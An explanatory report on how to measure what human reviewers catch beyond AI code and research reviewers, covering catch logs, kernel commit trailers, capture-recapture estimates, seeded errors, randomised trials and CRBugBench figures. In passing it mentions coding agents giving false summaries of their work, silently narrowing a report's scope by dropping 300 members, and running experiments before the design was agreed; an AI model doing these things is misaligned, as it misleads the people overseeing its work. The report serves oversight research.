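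Letting people decide those 280 cases raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3 per cent. When they also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The benefit of seeing the search results and quotations disappeared as people gained practice at the task.

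Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar danger across 3,957 questions on subjects such as reasoning, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. They recruited 416 people and took a vote of three for each question. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the vote of people working without help was right and a Claude Sonnet model was wrong. The researchers chose tasks that are hard for models, so this share would be lower in ordinary work.

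In another condition, people saw the model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong was 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent for people without help. A second type of help, in which Gemini divided the task into smaller parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the questions the models had got right. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, a team that wants people to catch the model's mistakes should be wary of help that mainly makes them agree with its answers.

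### Using the procedure without direct evidence

No published experiment appears to have given some non-experts the whole procedure and others none of it, then had both groups check the same AI-assisted program or report. It is therefore unknown how many more errors non-experts find with the procedure than by careful reading alone. An AI reviewer with the same seven instructions might also do most of the work faster. It could certainly add up the groups and rerun the spreadsheet, but it would have more trouble restating what the manager wanted to learn unless she had written that down.

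Until somebody runs such an experiment, a non-expert review that finds nothing is weak evidence that the work is right. But a specific finding doesn't depend on the reviewer's credentials when others can check it themselves, as anyone can check that 1,200 and 2,500 don't add up to 4,000.

The experiments with AI help also give the manager a reason to write down her restatement and prediction before reading the agent's summary or an AI reviewer's comments. She can then ask the AI for the relevant records and the best argument against its conclusion. A statistician who had only one hour to help her would probably help more by adding questions to her checklist than by reading this report, because she could reuse the questions on later reports.

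## How catches are recorded

When the gym's manager finds that the August invoices are too high, the developer can fix the program within the hour, and people may soon forget how the error was found. But if the company later wants to know whether the manager's checks are still worth her time after upgrading the AI reviewer, it needs a record of what each layer of review examined and found.

### One complete entry

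| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version examined | Billing program, commit `7c1e9a4` |
| Error | The August invoice for a £40 membership is £46.45 and should be £37.16 |
| Class | Specification that misses the intent |
| Severity | Critical, as it affects every August invoice |
| Caught by | Marketing manager, who worked out one invoice before opening the samples |
| Layers that had already passed this version | 212 automated tests; AI reviewer (Claude Opus 5, with the written requirements), four findings, none about August; accountant, five July invoices recalculated. The developer had read only the previous version |
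| Confirmation | The developer reproduced the £46.45 and checked the dates against the gyms' calendar |
| Fix | Commit `b20f6d3`, which changes "public holidays" to "every day the gyms are shut" in the requirements and the code, and adds a test that expects £37.16 |
| Time spent | Manager 25 minutes; developer 10 to confirm and 40 to repair |

A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. A full month on this plan costs £48 with tax. The program charged for 30 of August's 31 days, leaving out only the public holiday, but the gyms were open on only 24 days.

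Without the row on earlier layers, the entry still shows that the manager found a critical error, but not whether the AI reviewer had missed it. The AI reviewer may have examined the same version and missed the error. It may not have run since the last repair, and so had no chance to find the error. Or it may have reported the August week on Monday, and the manager may have read its comment before she opened the invoices. Only in the first case did a person catch something the AI reviewer had missed. A log of 30 such entries would be consistent with automation having missed all 30 errors or none of them.

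This row is also the hardest to fill in, because a layer that finds nothing normally leaves no record. Software can log every run of the tests and the AI reviewer, including the reviewer's model and instructions, but people have to write down what they checked. The accountant recalculated only the July invoices, so their approval is no evidence about August.

### Review threads and issue trackers

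Most studies of catches rely on records that people made for other purposes. One example is a GitHub review thread, which consists of a comment on a proposed change and any replies. The thread usually includes the version, the commenter and the problem, but seldom the severity or the time spent.

Most threads do not concern bugs. When Yang and colleagues collected threads for CRBugBench, simple rules removed two thirds of them, and a language model accepted only a tenth of a sample of the rest as bug reports. The rules also removed bots' comments, so the resulting list omits any bugs that AI reviewers caught at the time.

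Records of who opened a pull request or commented on it can be wrong. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests that their dataset labelled as human work but agents had opened, and 1,127 comments that it attributed to people but bots had written.

Issue trackers hold reports of errors that people noticed in use, so they are the main record of escapes. But many fixes never get a useful report. Yang and colleagues found 195,075 merged changes whose titles or labels suggested a fix, but only 57,725 (about 30 per cent) closed an issue with a description of at least 80 characters. Some of the others presumably corrected typos or other trivial errors.

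### Commit trailers in the Linux kernel

A commit trailer is a labelled line at the end of the message that describes a commit. Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines several that bear on catches:

| Trailer | What it records |
|---|---|
| `Fixes` | The earlier commit that introduced the bug |
| `Reported-by` | Who found the bug |
| `Closes` | A link to the report |
| `Tested-by` | Who tested the patch successfully |
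| `Reviewed-by` | Who reviewed the patch and considers it free of known serious problems |

The trailers can partly fill in the row on earlier layers, because a reader can look up the commit named in the `Fixes` trailer and see who reviewed it. However, authors keep a `Reviewed-by` line in later versions of a patch unless the patch has changed substantially, so the named reviewer may never have seen the faulty code.

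Catches made before a patch enters the kernel mostly disappear from this history. Patch authors describe changes between versions below a line of three dashes, and the tools remove these notes when they apply the patch. The standard text from the kernel's automatic test robot likewise requests `Reported-by` and `Closes` tags only for a fix in a separate commit, "not just a new version of the same patch", as shown in a message on a mailing list of openEuler (2025), a Linux distribution. The exchanges remain in the mailing-list archives, but readers have to search for them.

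The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI tools from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a person can certify that the code is legally fit to contribute. An assistant that finds a bug must note the commit and, unless the bug is trivial, try to build a reproducer, which is a program or input that triggers the bug. It must then write and test a fix, add a `Fixes` line and state whatever it could not test. These steps fill in several fields of a catch record. The reproducer is probably the most valuable because, according to the same rules, many unverified reports turn out to be invalid.

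The project has had less success in recording whether AI helped write a patch. At first, the kernel's documentation required an `Assisted-by` line with the model's name and version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal by the developer Christian Brauner to replace the model's name with "LLM", on the grounds that names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested listing what the model had done, such as design or tests. A later version of the rules adopted "LLM" without that list.

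Few contributors included the required line. A developer on the Linux Kernel Mailing List found it in 706 commits, about 5 per cent, of an early version of Linux 7.2. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that it appeared in about 10 per cent of the 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much wider. In October Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations remain useful even if some people ignore them, while Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that contributors should understand their code whatever tools they use. The newest version of the rules no longer mentions the line.

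LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a given defect. The post also quotes a news report that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but want that information in the cover letter, an introductory email that does not become part of the code's history.

The line was already a poor guide for research. Suppose that 50 of every 100 commits involved AI and 10 of those 50 carried the line. Of the 90 commits without it, 40 would still be AI-assisted, so a researcher who treated all 90 as human work would be wrong about 44 per cent of them.

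### Orthogonal Defect Classification

Free-text descriptions of errors are hard to count, so some companies assign each defect to fixed categories. A well-known scheme is Orthogonal Defect Classification, which Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published in 1992. "Orthogonal" means the categories should not overlap, so each defect gets one value for each attribute.

Whoever finds a defect records the activity under way (such as an inspection or a system test), the condition that exposed the defect (the trigger), and the effect on the customer. Whoever repairs it records what had to change, the type of defect, and whether something was missing, incorrect or unnecessary. In the gym's program, the crash on members with no leaving date counts as a missing check, and the discount that comes off after tax counts as an incorrect algorithm.

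A team can then compare the mix of defects between stages. For example, if testers keep finding that whole functions are missing, the design reviewers probably overlooked the gaps. The distinction between missing and incorrect code is also useful for comparing people and AI, because both have trouble with omissions. But the scheme records only the activity that exposed a defect, not the earlier layers that failed to catch it. It also predates coding agents by decades and has no obvious category for a false summary of an agent's work.

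### Tracing a fix back to its cause

To find out which reviewers missed an error, a researcher first has to know which change introduced it. If no developer has written a `Fixes` line, the usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who described it in 2005. It works backwards from the repair:

1. Find a change that fixed a known bug, usually through a linked issue.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
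3. For each line, use the `git blame` command to find the last commit that had touched it.
4. Treat that commit as the source of the bug. If the lines lead to several pull requests, Yang and colleagues choose the one behind the largest share of them.

Suppose the gym's agent writes the faulty line `return fee * 1.2 - discount` in March. In May the developer renames `fee` to `monthly_fee`, and in July somebody corrects the order of tax and discount. `git blame` points to the May commit because it was the last to change the line before the fix, so SZZ wrongly identifies the renaming as the source.

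When a bug is an omission, such as a missing log of failed payments, the repair may only add lines, which leaves SZZ with nothing to trace. A repair that also tidies unrelated code leads SZZ to changes that had nothing to do with the bug. Sometimes no commit introduced the bug, as when a line was correct until the tax rules changed.

Yang and colleagues ran SZZ on 10,784 fixes and linked 8,846 of them to an earlier pull request. They kept up to twelve links per project, favouring those where one pull request accounted for most of the traced lines. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37 per cent of the remaining 1,168 links. Because a model made these judgements, the figure is not a measured error rate, but it suggests that SZZ is unreliable without a further check. Each wrong link also distorts a test of reviewers by counting a miss when they fail to find a bug that was not in the change.

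### An audit trail for research claims

Eigner and colleagues propose that the people and tools checking AI-produced research create a record as they work. The record starts with a frozen list of claims, copied word for word before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a claim with an easier one. The AI formulates each claim separately for each tool. It may not translate one tool's code into another's, because that would spread a single misreading to all of them. It also turns each formulation back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", for comparison with the claim.

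An auditor, which may also be an AI, gets the frozen claims, the source and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of the AI that built them. The auditor works out from scratch which artefact checks which claim, and runs perturbation tests on the checks. Every mismatch goes into a deviation log with its location, type, severity (critical, major or minor) and what it leaves unestablished. A critical deviation stops the audit until a person decides what to do.

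In the gym's discount report, the agent's script left out 300 members with incomplete records. If the frozen claim covers all members, the auditor would log a narrowed scope. This deviation would be at least major, because the population is one of a statistical claim's quantitative details.

Each claim then receives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict, from worst to best | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something other than the claim |
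| Undecided | The audit cannot establish whether they match, for example because the claim is ambiguous |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed, and the audit lists the gaps |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's |
| Faithful | The checks found no difference |

If several verdicts apply, the worst one counts. A changed statement ranks as worse than a failed proof because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

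A person makes decisions at four points:

1. Before the run, the person states the claims, the conditions for accepting them and any interpretation that the AI must use.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted ambiguous claims.
3. After the audit, the person decides whether to retry each deviation, accept it with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop with a negative verdict.
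4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and settles borderline items in a report on who decided what.

This last document, the dialog report, attributes decisions to the human or the AI. It counts the messages in which one corrected the other and so changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for acceptance. For each turning point, it quotes the decisive words and lists the human's and the AI's contributions side by side. It gives no overall "AI share" because a correction to an idea and a thousand lines of code have no common unit. A dialog report can also reveal errors that leave no trace in the result, such as an AI running experiments before anyone had agreed on their design.

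### The two-claim example

On 21 October 2026 Eigner and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check two claims with the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The second was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ for non-negative x is 0.37. This second claim was ambiguous, and the system split it into an exact and a rounded reading before running any tool.

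| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the tool | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum is at least 0.365 and below 0.375 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

MATLAB could not prove the first claim directly, so Claude wrote n as 6k + r, with a remainder r from 0 to 5. MATLAB then confirmed for each r that 6 divides every coefficient of (6k + r)³ − (6k + r). These six cases cover all natural numbers, but the claim that every n has this form appeared only in a code comment. When Claude translated the code back into plain language, it marked this step as unchecked by MATLAB.

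For the second claim, MATLAB found the value 1/e at x = 1 but, unlike the other two tools, could not prove that this was the maximum.

The example covers only the tools, and Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit or write a dialog report for it. They have not measured how many mismatches the framework finds or how much time it takes. They describe a version for statistics but have not tested the framework empirically outside mathematics. One AI also wrote the formulations for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times.

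Still, unlike most catch logs, the design lets a later reader see which tools had passed a claim before somebody found a mismatch, because it keeps every tool's result for every claim, including failures and inconclusive runs.

### Biases in catch logs

Silent fixes are corrections that nobody records. Coding agents make them often. The gym's agent may fail its tests 15 times before it hands over the program, and some of those failures are errors caught by an automated check. A log that starts when the developer first sees the code omits these catches, so it understates what automation contributes. Developers also make silent fixes when they correct an error they notice while reading and don't log it.

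An approval without comments may follow an hour of careful reading or none, so it is hard to know how much reviewing took place. Most AI-written pull requests in the data of Duma and colleagues have no recorded review at all. Counting only reviews with comments makes reviewers seem to find something almost every time they look, while counting every approval as a full review makes them seem to have missed errors in code that they never read.

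Duplicate reports inflate the count of errors caught. One wrong tax rate in three functions may lead to three comments from the AI reviewer, another from a second model and a complaint from a member. The log should have one entry for this error, listing each person or model that found it independently. Deleting the later reports would remove the evidence that two layers can catch the same error.

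Counting unconfirmed reports as catches favours whichever layer reports the most. A change to the code after a comment is weak confirmation, since developers sometimes adopt bad suggestions. A reproducer is much stronger, but accepting only reproducers will undercount errors that no program can demonstrate. The developer needed the gyms' calendar as well as the program's output to confirm the August error.

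The order in which layers review a program can affect their recorded catches more than their ability does. Suppose a program has 100 errors, of which the AI reviewer would find 70 and an expert 50, with 40 in common, and the developer repairs what the first reviewer finds before the second begins. If the AI reviewer goes first, the log shows 70 catches for the AI reviewer and 10 for the expert. If the expert goes first, it shows 50 for the expert and 30 for the AI reviewer. Recording which layers had already examined each version shows the order, but not that an expert who went second would also have found 40 of the errors already repaired.

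## Measuring what human review adds to automation

The order of review affects how much human and automated review each appear to catch, so a study of what human review adds has to control which version each one examines. It also needs to test a falsifiable claim, for example that human review finds confirmed errors of a stated severity that automation missed in the same versions, and finds more of them than further automation would for the same money.

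The first half of that claim is easy to meet because almost any extra reviewer finds something, so whether the review is worth paying for depends on the second half. The claim also needs to define "human review", since a study of developers is weak evidence of what an accountant would find.

The gym makes too few changes to its program for such a study. Suppose instead that a software firm maintains billing programs for 200 gym chains and its coding agents write 6,000 changes a year.

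### Blind parallel review

In a blind parallel review, people and automation examine the same version without seeing each other's findings. Someone else then decides which findings are real and which describe the same error. Nobody repairs anything until everyone has finished, so the order of review can't affect the result.

Kim and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* journals comes close to this design. It used only papers whose original manuscript was public, so that the AI reviewers read the same uncorrected version as the journals' reviewers. Scientists judged every criticism, spending nearly ten minutes on each. For a billing firm that copied the design, this confirmation would probably be one of the largest costs.

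Suppose the firm does this for 200 changes. Automation finds 40 confirmed errors and people find 25, including 15 that automation also found:

| | Automation found it | Automation missed it |
|---|---|---|
| People found it | 15 | 10 |
| People missed it | 25 | Unknown |

The firm now knows of 50 errors, including 10 that only the human reviewers caught. If those 10 are severe enough, they establish the first half of the claim for these reviewers. To test the second half, the firm has to run additional automation on the same 200 changes and count how many of the 10 it finds, along with any new errors.

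### Estimating the unknown cell

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, gives an estimate for the errors that everyone missed. People found 15 of automation's 40 errors, or 37.5 per cent. If they find the same share of all errors, their 25 catches are 37.5 per cent of the total:

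total ≈ (40 × 25) / 15 ≈ 67.

About 17 errors would then remain. With small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (41 × 26) / 16 − 1, which gives 65.6. It also works when the two lists have no errors in common, when the simple formula would divide by zero.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues trace the method's use in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills that used planted errors. Basin replaced the planted errors with a second tester in 1973, and Eick and colleagues later applied the method to inspections of software designs.

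The calculation assumes that errors automation missed are no harder for people to find than those it caught, but they often are. Suppose the 200 changes really contain 100 errors. Automation found 40 of them and people found 25, so if their misses were independent, they would share about 10 catches. They share 15 because both tend to find the obvious errors, and the larger overlap lowers the estimate from 100 to 67. A correlation of only about 0.24 between their misses is enough to lower the estimate this much.

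*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measured the effect by simulation. Each simulated document had 30 defects and two inspectors, whose abilities varied between set-ups. In the set-ups below, each inspector had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one. The table gives the median error of the estimated total number of defects over 1,000 simulated inspections.

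| Defects in the document | Simple formula | Chapman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 3% too low | Correct |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 30% too low | 27% too low |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 57% too low | 53% too low |

Briand and colleagues found the same tendency with real inspectors at NASA, who had read requirements documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough. The billing firm should therefore keep a separate list for each reviewer instead of pooling everyone into "people" and "automation". *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a method that allows for correlation between inspectors. Two lists aren't enough to calculate that correlation, though, because the calculation requires the number of errors missing from both lists, which is unknown.

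Specialisation has the opposite effect. If people mostly find broken conventions and automation mostly finds crashes, they catch few of the same errors and the estimate comes out too high. Separate estimates for each class of error reduce both problems, as long as each class contains enough errors.

Mistakes in the lists also affect the estimate. If five of the people's ten unique catches are false alarms, the estimate should be 40 × 20 / 15, or 53, instead of 67. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, false entries in a second list multiply the estimated total by one over the second list's precision. Failing to recognise two descriptions of the same error also raises the estimate. If the firm overlooks 3 of the 15 matches, it estimates 83 errors and credits people with 13 unique catches instead of 10. For the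 NASA documents, two people went through all the lists to prevent this.

An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an inspection that finds 20 of 30 defects when the company requires 57 per cent. An estimate of 24 defects makes the inspection look 83 per cent effective instead of 67, but it passes either way. By the same standard, the billing firm might wrongly skip a second inspection, because its 50 known errors are 75 per cent of an estimated 67 but only 50 per cent of an actual 100.

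### Seeded errors

Researchers who plant errors know the total, so they can count the errors that both people and automation missed. If they plant 40 errors and people find 18 while automation finds 26, they can calculate recall for each and see which errors both missed. This makes planting errors the best design for measuring correlated misses.

The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. In Mills's method, a tester who finds 10 of 20 planted errors is assumed to have found half of the real ones too, so if the tester has found 15 real errors, the program should contain 30. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find. If planted errors are twice as likely to be found, the tester has found only a quarter of the real errors, and the program contains 60.

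Whether people or automation find more errors can depend on the mix of error types. Suppose people find 60 per cent of broken conventions and 20 per cent of execution errors, while automation finds 20 per cent of broken conventions and 90 per cent of execution errors. If the two types are equally common, automation finds 55 per cent of all errors and people find 40 per cent. If 80 per cent of the errors are broken conventions, people find 52 per cent and automation finds 34 per cent.

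Litvak says the most important limitation of the test on psychology papers is that the mixture of errors in real papers is unknown. As a remedy, Litvak considers weighting each type of error by how rarely reviewers catch it. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors of some type, there are presumably ten times as many as they report. But this fails for types that no reviewer catches, which may be the ones that matter most.

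A firm can make seeded errors more realistic by reintroducing mistakes that its own developers made and later fixed. The NASA documents contained such errors. With public code this is risky, because a model may have trained on the fix. Old bugs are also a biased sample, because they include only those that someone eventually noticed. People searching cluttered images miss rare targets more often than common ones. If reviewers do the same with errors, heavy seeding will make them look better than they are in everyday work.

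### Random assignment and later escapes

A third design measures what happens to users. After automation approves a change, the firm randomly chooses whether a person also reviews it. The firm releases both groups of changes and counts the escapes of each severity over the following months. If the groups are large enough, human review is the only systematic difference between them.

Without the random draw, the comparison can be badly misleading. Meta's RADAR system reviews low-risk code changes and can merge them without a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR had merged 331,720 changes. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

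RADAR selects changes that look safe, so those rates don't show that automated review works better than human review. One of its filters is a risk score that can, for example, catch 60 per cent of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10 per cent of all changes. The flagged changes would have six times the average incident rate and the rest 0.44 times, a 13.5-fold difference before any review. Adams and colleagues warn that they did not assign changes at random. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught them, but it is a judgement in hindsight.

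Random assignment is practical in a working company. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes two randomised trials during live code review at Meta in late 2024. The first found that reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches. In the second, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, and the delay disappeared. Both trials measured review time, which is much easier to observe than a defect that escapes review.

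Later bug fixes are a poor substitute for confirmed cases of defects that escaped review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers followed AI-assisted changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But they also followed AI-assisted changes with a new feature 4.8 points more often, and a defect shouldn't cause a new feature. When the analysis compared fixes with features directly, the excess was only 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. The developers were probably just busier. Counting an outcome that review should not affect, as this study did, is an easy safeguard for any trial of this kind.

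The main obstacle to a trial is the number of changes it needs. If 4 per cent of changes lead to a serious escape without human review and 3 per cent with it, a trial needs about 5,300 changes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The billing firm would take nearly two years to produce that many, and its AI reviewer would change several times in that period. The firm would also have to exclude changes that are too dangerous to release without a person's approval, so the trial could not measure human review where it may matter most.

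### Auditing what automation passed

The cheapest design is to have people examine a random sample of the outputs that automation approved. Every confirmed error in the sample is one automation missed, so the firm can estimate how common such errors are. If people find a serious error in 6 of 300 sampled changes, the rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. If the firm approved 6,000 changes, that interval corresponds to about 45 to 260 changes with a serious error these reviewers would find.

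METR's maintainers did a similar review of changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and human-written changes mixed in with them showed how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers recorded rejections, but a rejected change may not contain an error, so the billing firm would also have to confirm that each one does. An audit can't show which errors automation caught that people would have missed, so it doesn't compare people and automation as reviewers. To test the claim about equal spending, the firm would also have to run the additional automation on the sample.

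If reviewers find no errors in 300 changes, the true rate of detectable errors could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 changes with no errors found.

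The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the changes they check. If they find only half, an error rate of 2 per cent looks like 1 per cent, so the upper limit doubles to 2 per cent. The billing firm could then have up to 120 faulty changes a year even though its audit found none. The sample must also be random, so the limit would not apply if developers had picked the 300 changes because they found them interesting.

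### The 50, 71.9 and 82.1 per cent in CRBugBench

The best-known figures on combining people and AI reviewers come from CRBugBench, which tests agents on bugs that people confirmed and repaired. Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50 per cent of the public bugs, the best agent 71.9 per cent, and both together 82.1 per cent. All three are averages of two equal groups:

| Reviewer | Bugs humans caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average |
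|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The 100 and 0 per cent figures follow from how the groups are defined, and the 50 per cent figure follows from their equal size. Yang and colleagues add that they found almost equal numbers of both kinds of bug while collecting data, but that count covers only bugs that left a usable record.

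Human reviewers add 10.2 points to the agent's result, or about 102 of the 1,000 bugs, while the agent adds 32.1 points to theirs. The 10.2 points arise because Opus 5 missed 20.4 per cent of the human-caught bugs, which were half of the total. The reviewers' addition would be 4.1 points if they had caught 20 per cent of all the bugs, and 16.3 points if they had caught 80 per cent.

How much human review adds also depends on how many of the agent's findings are counted and on the date. Counting the agent's first ten findings instead of its first five raises its recall on the human-caught bugs to 86.0 per cent and reduces what people add to 7 points. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, people would have added about 20 points, roughly twice as much as they did with the model available five months later.

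The benchmark leaves out bugs that no human ever found. Suppose the same changes contain 500 such bugs, bringing the total to 1,500, and Opus 5 would find half of them. People would then have caught 33 per cent of the 1,500 bugs, Opus 5 about 65 per cent, and both together 71 per cent. The gain from adding human review would fall to 6.8 percentage points. These figures count trivial and severe bugs equally. People may well add more on private code, where agents do worse.

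CRBugBench therefore gives good evidence for the first half of the claim. Even with ten findings, the best agent of July 2026 missed about one in seven of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Testing the second half requires comparing costs.

### Spending the same money on automation

Review tools should be compared by their cost per additional error caught, not their average cost per error. In Litvak's test, the review tool Refine.ink cost about $500 for ten papers, or $8.77 for each planted error it caught. But the general-purpose models together had already caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding both commercial tools raised the total only to 93. Even if Refine.ink accounts for both additional errors, each cost about $250.

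CRBugBench allows the same calculation for code. The table starts from a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol and averages the two groups of bugs:

| Change to the review | Extra bugs caught per 100 | Extra cost per review | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a comprehensive list | 5.3 | None | None |
| Use Claude Opus 5 instead | 14.6 | $1.20 | $8 |
| Have a second agent improve the review | 2.2 | $1.86 | $84 |
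| Merge three reviews | 3.5 | $4.55 | $130 |
| Merge five reviews | 4.7 | $8.01 | $170 |

Suppose a human review takes half an hour and costs $40. After a single review by Sol, people would find another 17.2 bugs per 100 reviews, at about $230 per bug. Changing the instructions or the model is far cheaper, so a firm should do that first. After a review by Opus 5, people would find another 10.2 bugs per 100 reviews, at about $390 per bug.

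It is less clear what else $40 would buy once the firm uses Opus 5. The sum would pay for about 13 more Opus 5 reviews, but CRBugBench did not include that set-up. Asking Opus 5 for a longer list barely changed its first five findings. With Sol, going from three merged reviews to five cost about $300 per extra bug, and all of the gain came from bugs that humans had caught before merging. If extra Opus 5 reviews add as little, human review could be competitive even at $40, but differences of one or two benchmark points are too small to settle this.

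Every change in CRBugBench contains a known bug. If only one change in ten contained a bug, all these costs per bug would be ten times higher. The AI costs also leave out the time developers spend checking the findings. At five minutes each, checking six findings takes as long as the human review in this example. A fair comparison has to include that time in the cost of automation, and the time spent on people's false alarms in the cost of human review.

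### Sources of distortion

People who have seen the AI reviewer's report no longer review independently. In the experiment with GPT-4's reviews, Tufano and colleagues found that developers kept 89 per cent of the issues the model had raised but added few of the planted problems it had missed. A developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) expects colleagues to reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". People should therefore submit their findings before seeing the AI report. If the firm normally shows them the report, it can then do so and let them add to their review, which measures what they find both without the report and with it.

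Human judgements are noisy, so a study with one reviewer mostly measures that person's judgement. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. As Kim and colleagues recount, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The billing firm should use several reviewers and give some changes to two of them to see how much the unique catches depend on the reviewer.

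Repeated runs of an AI reviewer on the same case are not independent evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI reviewers three times on each of eight cases with planted defects. One set-up found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating the runs as 24 separate cases gives a p-value of 0.017, which would normally count as significant. When Kwon accounted for there being only eight cases, the p-value rose to 0.0625, which would not. Errors within a single change are related in the same way, so the analysis should treat the change as the unit.

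Researchers also have to check the findings themselves to avoid counting false alarms. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, developers either closed 26.2 per cent of an AI tool's comments without acting on them or marked them "Won't Fix", but neither response proves that a comment was wrong. The checkers should not know whether a finding came from a person or a model, so researchers need to rewrite all findings in one plain style first.

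Finally, the AI reviewer may change during the study. Litvak warns that several model names are aliases whose providers update the model behind them, and the two commercial tools had no version number. An update may not improve detection of every bug. In CRBugBench, switching between some models raised overall recall but missed up to 8.9 per cent of bugs that the earlier model had caught. It is safest to run all the AI reviews within a few days, save every output, and record the date.

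### A protocol

The billing firm could complete the reviews and the comparison in about three months, and then watch for escapes for another six:

1. Write down the claim, the severity scale, the budget and the method of analysis before anyone reviews anything. Only critical and major errors count.
2. Draw 300 changes at random from those that passed the automated checks, and freeze each version.
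3. Run the firm's usual AI reviewer on all 300 and put its reports aside.
4. Have at least six developers who know the code review the changes without seeing those reports. They spend up to half an hour on each change and log their time and findings.
5. Spend the same amount per change on further automation. Choose the best set-up beforehand on other changes, and include the cost of checking its findings in its budget.
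6. Combine all the findings and remove their origin. Two developers who took no part in the reviews confirm each one with a reproducer or a written rule, rate its severity, and match duplicates.
7. Separately, put 40 old bugs from the firm's private history back into other changes, and mix these in with the 300 to measure each layer's recall.
8. Count the confirmed errors that the usual AI reviewer missed, and compare how many people found with how many the further automation found.
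9. Follow the 300 changes for six months and record any escapes that every layer missed.

Step 6 takes more than 330 hours for 2,000 findings at ten minutes each, so the firm may reasonably drop findings that their original reviewer rated as minor.

Suppose people find 18 serious errors that the usual AI reviewer missed, the further automation finds 7, and 4 errors are found by both. People alone then found 14, and the further automation alone found 3. If both were equally good and each error was in a different change, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 studies. This would be strong evidence for human review at this firm. If the figures were reversed, the firm should spend the money on automation.

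A split of 8 to 6 would be inconclusive, and the firm would need a larger sample of changes. If people found no serious errors and caught half of the planted ones, then by the audit arithmetic up to about 2 per cent of changes could still contain a serious error that automation missed. The firm would have no evidence that human review is worth its cost, though this would not prove the review useless.

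The kinds of errors matter as much as the number. If 12 of the 14 errors people caught involve tax rules, the firm should have a person review changes to tax calculations and let automation approve more of the rest. It should also write those rules down, give them to the AI reviewer and run the reviewer again on the frozen versions. If the reviewer now finds 10 of the 12 errors, the experts' knowledge was valuable, but the firm may no longer need them to read every change.

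The firm can rerun the 14 catches whenever it adopts a new model. These reruns can show that people have lost an old advantage, but not whether they still find new errors, so the firm should also repeat the blind review on a fresh sample.
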